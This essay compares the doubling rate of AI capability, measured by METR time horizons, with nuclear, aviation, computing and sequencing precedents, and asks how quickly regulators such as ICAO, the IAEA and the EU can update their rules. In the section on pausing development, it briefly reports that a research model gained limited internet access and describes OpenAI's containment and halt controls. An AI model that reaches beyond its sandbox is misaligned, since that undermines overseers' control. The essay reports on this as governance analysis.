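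The United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel less than four years after ChatGPT's release. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, almost 14 years after the first Soviet bomb test and eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the same report, the White House and the Chinese government described the AI deal in almost the same words, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

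Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone can switch the system off.

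Rivalry still limits what the United States and China can agree on. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the meeting. A government trying to slow its rival's progress has reason to keep talking about accidents, but also to avoid any limit that would bind both sides equally.

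### How many doublings fit into twelve years

The IAEA opened 12 years after the first bomb test. A simple calculation gives an idea of how far a technology could advance during a delay of that length:

number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

growth = 2^(number of doublings)

| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in 12 years | Growth in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest nuclear yield, at the 1945 to 1954 rate | 10.8 months | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
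| AI time horizon, at the rate for models since 2019 | 7 months | 20.6 | About 1.6 million times |
| AI time horizon, at the November 2026 rate | 3.6 months | 40 | About 1.1 trillion times |

These figures are illustrations and would make very poor forecasts. The nuclear figure implies that bombs would grow from Fat Man's 21 kt to more than 200 Mt by August 1957, only 12 years later. The largest explosion by then was Castle Bravo, at 15 Mt, so the calculation is about 14 times too high.

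GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026. Multiplying that by the AI figure of 1.1 trillion gives 44 trillion hours, about as much work as all the world's workers do in six years. No human expert could attempt such a task, so METR could not measure whether a model had reached that level. Growth might slow down or speed up long before then. A doubling of explosive yield has no fixed equivalent in hours of work, so the table cannot show that AI would change the world 100 million times as much as the hydrogen bomb did.

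Projections over shorter periods are more meaningful. The IAEA opened 3.6 years after Eisenhower's speech. If governments began negotiating now and opened an AI agency in the same time, the time horizon would meanwhile double about 12 times at the current rate, from 40 hours to roughly 90 years of one person's work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would double about six times and reach a year and a half.

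## How rules are updated once they exist

An agency that took years to set up can still act quickly if governments have given it an easy way to change its rules. Since 1947, ICAO's members have been able to amend the annexes that contain its standards without ratifying a new treaty. The IAEA has had more trouble, because many new safeguards apply only in countries that have individually accepted them.

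### ICAO's amendment procedure

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A panel of experts | No fixed limit |
| First review | The Air Navigation Commission | No fixed limit |
| Consultation | Member states and industry | At least three months for states |
| Final recommendation | The Air Navigation Commission | No fixed limit |
| Adoption | The Council of 36 states, by a two-thirds vote | One meeting |
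| Objection | All 193 members, a majority of which can block the change | At least three months |
| Notice of differences | Any state that will not comply | A date set for each amendment |

The commission has 19 expert members (ICAO, *Air Navigation Commission*). It sends the panel's draft out for comment and revises it before the Council votes (Uniting Aviation, *The making of a new ICAO Standard*). The convention contains the voting rules (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948).

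Under these rules, 24 governments can adopt a standard for 193 countries, and 97 would have to object to stop it. A government that does nothing accepts the change. Amending the convention itself is much harder, because it takes a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, in which every member has a seat, and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, or 129 countries today. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, needs consensus for every change to its lists. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates on its own.

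ICAO can adopt a standard that a minority of states opposes because a state that dislikes it can report a "difference" and keep its own rule. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 53 to Annex 11* (2024) gives the timetable for one change to the air traffic rules. The Council adopted the change on 18 March 2024, and states had until 22 July to object and until 28 October to report differences.

ICAO says that a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, which confirms the figure Hausenloy and Dennis cited in arguing against ICAO as a model for AI. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon of leading AI models would grow about a hundredfold in two years. It would more than triple over the two three-month periods for comments and objections combined.

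Update times vary widely around the average. In January 2025 a fire, probably from a lithium battery in an overhead compartment, destroyed an airliner. An ICAO panel studied the problem that October, according to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*. On 27 March 2026, 14 months after the fire, the Council limited passengers to two power banks each and banned recharging them on board. The limits took effect the same day, according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*. The Council could act this quickly partly because the limits are in a set of detailed instructions on dangerous goods rather than in an annex.

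Rules for tracking aircraft over the oceans took much longer. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. In late 2015 the Council adopted a rule requiring airlines to track large aircraft at least every 15 minutes, but it did not apply until November 2018 (AIN, *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting*, 2015). A stronger rule requires an aircraft in distress to transmit its position every minute without help from the crew. It has applied only since January 2025, almost 11 years after the disappearance, and only to newly built aircraft. Australia's accident investigators expect the rule to have limited effect for decades because airlines will keep flying older planes (ATSB, *Aircraft tracking*).

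Passengers could obey the power bank rule immediately, but distress tracking required manufacturers to design, certify and install new equipment, so most of the delay came after ICAO had decided what to require. An AI company could follow many new rules by changing software, so an AI agency that copied ICAO's procedure might get results sooner than ICAO does. A rule that required new features in chips would take longer to carry out, as distress tracking did.

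ICAO's members also want the standards to change slowly. Their policy is to amend each annex no more than once a year, because many countries struggle to keep their national rules up to date with more than 12,000 international provisions. The Council can skip the consultation when it considers a matter urgent. The United States complained in a working paper for the 2022 Assembly, *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, that several standards had deadlines that were impossible to meet worldwide. It suggested issuing some rules first as recommendations and making them binding later.

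One article of the convention exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Aircraft designers need this exemption because they commit to a design years before it flies. It would fit AI particularly badly. At the current rate, the AI time horizon would double ten times in three years, so the exemption would cover models with time horizons a thousand times as long as those of the models that prompted the rule.

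### Four versions of nuclear safeguards

| Version | What prompted it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | The IAEA's first supply of reactor fuel, to Japan in 1959 | Inspection of reactors under 100 megawatts of heat |
| 1965 | Larger reactors and growing nuclear trade | General rules for reactors of any size, with fuel plants added in 1966 and 1968 |
| 1972 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Safeguards on all nuclear material in a country |
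| 1997 | Iraq's secret weapons programme | Wider declarations, and access to places a country has not declared as nuclear facilities |

The second version was a response to growth in the industry, as countries moved from research reactors to power stations. The 1961 rules applied only up to 100 megawatts. The IAEA's board removed that limit in February 1964, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), and appointed a working group the same day to review the whole system. The board approved the revised system 19 months later.

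*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the later revisions. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and a committee of nearly 50 countries began work that June on the agreements it required. The committee finished in March 1971, after 82 meetings, and the IAEA published the text in June 1972. Until then, a country could have some reactors under safeguards and others outside them.

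Under the new agreements, inspectors checked what each country had declared. Iraq had signed such an agreement, and its declared facilities passed inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors wide access to the country, and they found undeclared work on enriching uranium, separating plutonium and designing a weapon. The IAEA already had the right to ask for special inspections elsewhere in a country, but it had not known where to look. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the focus on declared sites was a practice, not a legal requirement.

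IAEA inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's accounts were correct, but after 1991 they also had to check that countries' accounts were complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to find ways of doing this, which it planned to finish in two years. North Korea made the work more urgent that year by refusing a special inspection. The IAEA could introduce some measures under its existing powers, such as unannounced inspections and taking samples at declared sites to look for traces of secret work. Other measures required new legal authority, so in May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries could add to their existing ones.

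The six-year delay had little to do with fast-changing technology. For one of its enrichment methods, Iraq used the same process that American engineers had used to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The inspectors missed it because they were looking in the wrong places. Mayhew (2023) finds that much of the development of safeguards has been a reaction to outside events, though the IAEA can also act before a crisis.

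New safeguards also reach countries slowly, because the IAEA needs their consent, and a country hiding nuclear activity has an obvious reason to refuse. ICAO standards, by contrast, apply unless a member opts out. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) left agreements made under the 1961 rules unchanged unless every country involved asked for the new ones. The Additional Protocol is voluntary too. By 2020, 23 years after the board approved it, it was in force in 136 countries, including 54 of the 63 that had both nuclear facilities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

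### Rules that fix an amount of computing power

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion) poses "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26, and California used the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

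Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover those only after training. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that computing power serves as a substitute because a company knows before training how much it will use. Regulating computing power also spares small developers, who cannot afford large training runs.

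As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Belfield notes that regulators intended the 10^26 threshold to rise for this reason.

Developers are also learning to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and takes 10^26 operations to train. The time until someone could train its equal with 10^25 would be:

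8 months × ln 10 ÷ ln 2 = 26.6 months

By Epoch's central estimate, a model that only just reached the American threshold could be matched in a little over two years by one trained below the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of five to 14 months per halving of the computation needed would make the period anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. One halving would bring an equally capable model down to the EU threshold, so a developer could probably have trained one before the Act became law without crossing that threshold.

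A regulator must therefore keep raising the threshold to cover only the leading companies, but keep lowering it to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, so no single threshold can do both. The thresholds are also based only on the computing power used in training, so they don't reflect what a model gains by writing out its reasoning when someone uses it.

The European Commission has the strongest power to adjust. It can change the threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. ICAO's procedure similarly treats a lack of objection as consent. The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts, which makes an outdated threshold less harmful. Developers of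 models above the threshold can argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk.

American officials have less power to update the rules. President Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce update the threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from the start of 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

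The EU has phased in its rules. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a separate set of rules, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not change the computing threshold.

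### Rules that fix a duty

Legislators can avoid predicting the technology by setting duties that apply to whatever models companies build. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

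New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts at the same time. It goes further by requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

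A duty to report incidents will not go out of date as quickly as a computing threshold, but legislators still need a number to decide who must report. California and New York both use annual revenue of $500 million, and California combines this with a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape most of these requirements.

The other weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company that chooses the wrong tests can follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model. The Comet's makers had a duty to make fatigue failures "extremely remote", and nobody could tell that they had not met it. Audits may help, though an auditor can check more easily whether a company followed its plan than whether the plan was good.

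The White House has set shorter deadlines without a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

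The minimum standards are due about four months after signature, roughly the time ICAO gave states just to object to Amendment 53. Negotiators saved time by making the commitments voluntary and involving only six companies, all of which do business in the United States. A company that breaks its promise may face political pressure but no fine under the accord. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing which standards to apply.

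### Testing time and release intervals

Whatever form a rule takes, somebody has to test the models. METR said in 2026 that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The test runs should take only about a day, but staff first have to arrange access, learn how the new model behaves and choose the software that lets it use tools. They often have to restart runs because equipment breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

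OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a two-week test would take up a little under a quarter of the interval. The share was similar for the Boeing 707, whose nine-month certification took about a fifth of the average interval between Boeing's first new jets. But that certification covered the whole aircraft, while METR's evaluation measures one ability and does not establish that a model is safe.

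One team also has to test models from many companies. From September to November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot released at least five major models between them. Testing five models one after another, at two weeks each, would have taken ten of those 13 weeks. METR does not try to test every model. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no published time horizon, citing limited capacity.

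METR is trying to speed up the process, but longer tasks will slow it down. An agent five times as fast as a human expert would still need 80 hours for one attempt at a task that takes the expert 400 hours. Testers can use more computers to run many attempts at once, but this doesn't shorten any single attempt.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers can save time by starting before a model is finished. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

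Embedded assessors can learn a company's tools once instead of at every release, and can watch a model's abilities develop during training. They can also examine models that the company uses internally but never sells, which tests tied to public release would miss. This matters if AI is speeding up AI research, because the most capable models may then do much of their work before the public hears of them.

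The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas these assessors are there by agreement and cannot stop a release. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. METR's first long assessment at Anthropic had already shown the drawbacks of such redactions. Few people are qualified to do this work, and both companies are relying on METR.

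### Pausing development

The gap between rules and technology would also close if the technology slowed down. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

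In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to keep testing whether the barriers hold. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. The company introduced "safety cases", which require developers to present evidence that a system is safe enough, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does.

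Stopping training for 11 days was therefore practical, and OpenAI used the pause to fix a specific fault. The pause hardly affected the overall pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, 11 days without progress would leave a company's time horizon about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's competitors were not obliged to stop.

Giving a slow agency time to work would require a much larger slowdown. If governments wanted the time horizon to double only once during a two-year ICAO-style amendment, progress would have to be almost seven times slower than it was in November 2026. Alternatively, developers could continue at full speed for 3.6 months and stop for the other 20.

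When the nuclear powers paused testing from 1958 to 1961, they could detect many violations from the debris of the explosions. A training run leaves no such trace outside the data centre. AI researchers could also keep working on new designs during a pause, as weapons scientists did then, so the first models after a long pause might be a larger step than usual.

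## Is AI's speed different in kind or only in degree?

Hatz lists "the unprecedented speed of AI progress" among the differences that researchers stress between AI and nuclear technology. The doubling times of bombs, missiles and airliners help test whether that speed is unprecedented.

If AI's speed differs only in degree, regulators could keep up by doing the same work faster, with more staff and shorter deadlines, but if it differs in kind, some of that work would fail however fast they did it. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a change in budget, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle it. If the pace comes from companies buying more chips, it should slow once they can no longer afford as many, but regulators have to deal with it in the meantime.

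### The doubling times side by side

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest nuclear yield | 1945 to 1954 | 11 months | 2.2 times |
| Nuclear yield per kilogram | 1945 to 1960 | 17 months | 1.6 times |
| Missile range | 1944 to 1957 | 2.8 years | 1.3 times |
| Airliner cruising speed | 1936 to 1958 | 13.8 years | 1.05 times |
| Airliner seats × speed | 1936 to 1958 | 5.1 years | 1.15 times |
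| AI time horizon, older trend | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AI time horizon, latest estimate | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

All of these periods come from the steep part of each technology's growth. AI's latest rate is three times that of nuclear yield and about 46 times that of airliner speed.

The table is most useful to someone setting a numerical limit in a rule. A limit set at twice today's level would last almost 14 years for airliner speed, 11 months for nuclear yield and less than four months for AI time horizons. The table is not useful for ranking the technologies by how much they changed the world, because a doubling means something different in each row.

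### Kilotons and working hours

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, but the damage a bomb can do grows more slowly than its yield. By the cube-root rule for blast, doubling the yield increases the damaged area only about 1.6 times, so the nuclear doubling time is 11 months when measured by yield and 16 months when measured by area.

An hour of human work is a much less settled unit, because it depends on who does the work. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people who tried METR's tasks and failed would raise the measured horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from their everyday work about ten times as fast as the experts METR hired.

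Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, so one more unit does not always mean the same amount of improvement. That would make these measures even more limited than the Celsius scale, which has equal steps but no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

An exponentially growing time horizon may not mean exponentially growing capability, even though hours have equal steps and a zero, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder. A mathematics student might need an hour for a question that would take an educated outsider weeks of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as capable. If the time people need does grow this way, an AI model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The data fit this pattern, since according to *General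 capability*, each additional 6% of the total score on METR's tasks goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

Treating horizons as amounts of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one update would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

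This is a good objection to the claim that a tenfold horizon means tenfold intelligence. It weakens the comparison of doubling times less, because a rule that specified a horizon in hours would go out of date at the measured rate whatever the hours meant. The same caution applies to nuclear weapons, since Castle Bravo had 714 times the yield of Fat Man but was not 714 times as useful militarily.

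### Precedents for AI's speed

Over nine years, nuclear yield grew about two-thirds as fast as AI's older trend and a third as fast as the latest AI estimate. For eighteen months in 1951 and 1952, however, it grew slightly faster than even the latest estimate. "Unprecedented" is therefore too strong a word for AI's rate of growth, although AI has kept up its fast pace for longer than eighteen months.

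No single AI model has come close to the jump of 1945, when the power of the best explosives per unit of weight doubled more than eleven times at once. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which surprised professional forecasters, was 1.3 doublings of the time horizon. An AI model that jumped eleven doublings from the current horizon of 40 hours could complete tasks that take a person about 40 working years.

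#### Computing

Computer chips have improved more slowly than AI, but for much longer. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one about every two years, the rate known as Moore's law. The rates METR has reported imply roughly 16 doublings of the AI time horizon since 2019.

Supercomputers improved faster than single chips because their builders also used more chips. The fastest machine on the Top500 list, a ranking published since 1993, performed about 60 billion calculations a second in June 1993 and 1.1 billion billion in June 2022:

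doubling time = 29 × 0.693 ÷ 16.7 = 1.20 years, or about 14 months

#### Gene sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracks what its laboratories spend on reading DNA. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives its figures as over $95 million for one human genome in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 180,000 in just under 21 years:

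halving time = 20.7 × 0.693 ÷ 12.1 = 1.19 years, or about 14 months

NHGRI compares this fall with Moore's law. At one halving every two years, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in 2022.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest after laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. It fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to $47,000 in January 2010, halving every 3.7 months. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes 2008 as a decade of cost reduction in one year, but at the pace of the preceding years, that year's drop would have taken closer to seven years.

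Part of the fall may reflect a change in the sequencing task. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the figures since 2008 are for human genomes assembled using an existing genome as a guide, which takes less sequencing than starting from scratch. The figures also leave out most of the cost of analysing the data. The fall later slowed, and from late 2015 to 2022 the cost halved only about every five years. The manufacturer Illumina said in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, according to Front Line Genomics.

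The fall in the price of sequencing is more fairly compared with the fall in the computing power needed to run an AI model of a fixed ability than with time horizons, which measure what a machine can do at all. Forethought estimates that this computing power falls tenfold each year. That is a halving every 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace of sequencing from 2007 to 2010. On price, then, AI has a close precedent in sequencing, which most people never noticed speeding up. But a cheaper AI agent can act on what it finds, while a cheaper genome only gives a doctor or scientist more to read.

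### Four reasons to think AI differs in kind

| Claim about AI | What researchers have measured | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has no plateau | No slowdown in time horizons so far | Growth will continue |
| Many abilities improve together | Exponential growth in several fields | Work that needs judgment will improve as fast |
| Copies spread at once | People can download an open-weight model within hours | None needed |
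| AI helps to build its successor | Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast | Each speed-up will cause another |

#### No plateau

In September 2024, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *AI and the A-bomb*, a comparison of AI and nuclear weapons by Klyman and Piliero (2024). Their table of similarities and differences lists rapid evolution as common to both, but they write that only AI "has advantages that don't plateau". They give no data for this entry, and their main argument for treating AI differently is that its development is spread across many companies and countries.

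In 1954, after nine years of growth, an analyst could have made a similar claim about nuclear weapons, but the largest test came seven years later. METR sees no slowdown in its data, but measurements from the early part of an S-shaped curve cannot support a claim about AI's future.

A better argument rests on the word "advantages". Bombs stopped growing largely because more yield was no longer useful. AI Impacts notes that the United States even planned to replace a bomb of up to 360 kt with the B61-12, which has a yield of at most 50 kt. Additional missile range likewise stopped being useful once a missile could reach any target.

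Making AI better at a single task can eventually stop being useful. The best chess programs never lose to people any more, so making them stronger matters mainly when they play each other. But a company whose model has mastered one task can sell the next model for another, while an air force had no other use for a bigger explosion. It is therefore reasonable to expect demand for better AI to last longer than demand for bigger bombs. Designers might still fail to meet that demand if they run short of chips, electricity or new ideas.

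#### Many abilities at once

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons grew tenfold a year in both software and another field, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's would be only two years behind.

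That condition is uncertain. Models have improved less on work that needs judgment, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam argues that tests that a computer can score select for clear-cut tasks and omit the messiness of real work.

AI has a wider range of uses than bombs or airliners, but so do computers. Better chips improved payrolls, weather forecasts and missile guidance at the same time. An aviation authority has to understand one kind of machine, whereas a single AI model might concern the authorities for medicines, banking and computer security in the same week. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Having more regulators and coordinating them better would be expensive but could in principle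 deal with this, so the difference is one of degree.

#### Instant copies

The claim about copying doesn't depend on a forecast, and it describes a problem that regulators could not solve afterwards by acting faster. Klyman and Piliero point out that governments can often detect when a country moves reactors, nuclear fuel or centrifuges across a border, but have no similar way to track a file.

Regulators can stop the release of an open-weight model only if they act before it is published. A required approval process that takes two years can therefore stop a model that a two-day response after publication could not. Ordinary software has spread in the same way for decades, so AI is not unique here either. But ordinary software does not usually give its users the general abilities that make governments worry about AI.

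#### A technology that builds its successor

People who compare AI progress to a nuclear explosion are often thinking of the chain reaction rather than the jump of 1945. Grace explains that little happens as engineers add uranium to a pile until it reaches a critical mass, when a chain reaction begins that goes much faster than the engineers did. The corresponding claim about AI is that at some level of ability, each improvement will set off the next one faster than researchers can follow.

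A twofold acceleration at Anthropic does not show that AI has reached such a point. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

One reason for doubt, from Cotra's own analysis, is that as the easier improvements run out, AI must speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. In a nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, each atom is no harder to split than the last. If AI's feedback loop does overcome this growing difficulty, it would be the clearest difference in kind on the list, but nobody has measured whether it does.

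### Bhidé's case that AI is gradual

The economist Amar Bhidé rejects the idea that AI is advancing quickly. In *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), he compares AI to technologies that evolved slowly, such as telephones and vaccines, and says that people who talk of "warp speed" confuse a mania with useful progress. By then, developers had been working on AI for more than seven decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 40 years after an IBM researcher wrote a chess program. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but failed commercially.

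Bhidé treats the atomic bomb as an exception that wartime urgency made possible. That urgency explains the bomb of 1945 better than it explains later developments, since nuclear yield grew fastest in the early 1950s.

The evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's abilities improve gradually. It took 40 years to get from an early chess program to one that beat the world champion. AI models went from solving about 5% of the hardest FrontierMath problems to nearly all of them in 14 months. AI also improved faster than its earlier trend. Cotra estimated that growth at the 2019 to 2025 rate would produce a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached about twice that in September.

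Bhidé also reported that large language models were "productivity killers" because checking their answers for errors took so long, and he dreaded the software they would write. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and workers in general report that AI saves them time. These workers are only estimating the time saved, but their reports are better evidence than one person's experience with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

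The essay's argument that machine learning needs reliable feedback from unambiguous outcomes, and that human ambiguity would limit its useful scope, has held up better. It describes fairly well where models still lag, and most workers use AI for only a small share of their hours. Bhidé was wrong about the pace of invention, at least where a computer can check the result, but has so far been closer to the truth about how quickly AI changes ordinary work.

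Bhidé also argues that courts, police and legislatures adapt to new technology case by case, so there is no need for a grand design. British regulators dealt with the Comet in much the same way, which worked because each failure was visible and they could ground the remaining aircraft. This approach would work less well for an AI model that criminals had already copied.

### Dividing the speed of technology by the speed of rules

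A technology that doubles every year is no problem for a regulator who can change the rules every month. One that doubles every five years could still defeat a regulator who needs thirty. What matters in such cases is how far the technology moves while officials are writing a rule:

doublings per rule = time to make the rule ÷ doubling time

Britain changed its requirements for fatigue tests 27 months after it grounded the Comet. Airliner capacity, in seats multiplied by speed, doubled about every 61 months:

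27 ÷ 61 = 0.44 doublings, or growth of 36%

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 51 months later. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which suits most of that period, the AI time horizon changed much more:

51 ÷ 7 = 7.3 doublings, or growth of about 160 times

The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

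The European figure is about 17 times the British one. AI's doubling time was almost nine times shorter, and the law took nearly twice as long, so most of the difference came from the speed of the technology. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because a British board was amending one technical requirement while the EU was writing a law for 27 countries. But if the EU had also finished in 27 months, the time horizon would still have grown about 14-fold.

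The largest nuclear yield doubled more than seven times, about nine and a half, between the first bomb test and the opening of the IAEA. This did little harm to the IAEA because it counts nuclear material, not yield. The number of doublings therefore matters only when a rule depends on the quantity that is growing, as with computing thresholds and tests that officials must redesign for each generation of models.

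Rules about behaviour can remain useful as technology changes. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft. It does not limit the weapons on board, so it did not go out of date when navies bought better missiles. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. A duty to report incidents would probably remain useful as AI changes. A duty to report training runs would need a threshold for what counts as large, and that threshold would need updating.

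The ratio also offers a way to tell when a difference in degree would become one in kind. Suppose an agency takes 14.4 months to update a rule. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the agency faces four doublings per update, or two if it learns to work twice as fast. But if the doubling time halves with each new rule, an agency that still takes 14.4 months faces four doublings, then eight, then 16. The number would keep growing at any fixed speed of rule-making, so the agency would have to keep getting faster to hold it steady.

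The evidence on whether AI is accelerating in this way is mixed. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6 months, but Gregory Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration in 2024 comes from the tests. METR's test set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, models improving at a steady rate would seem to speed up as they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Epoch's index shows a similar acceleration, but many new mathematics and coding tests appeared at about the same time, so it may have the same flaw.

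Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It also cannot account for the growth from five hours to 40 since late 2025, because by then leading models could already do tasks far longer than the short ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed also suggests real acceleration, although METR's time horizons show no further speed-up during 2026.
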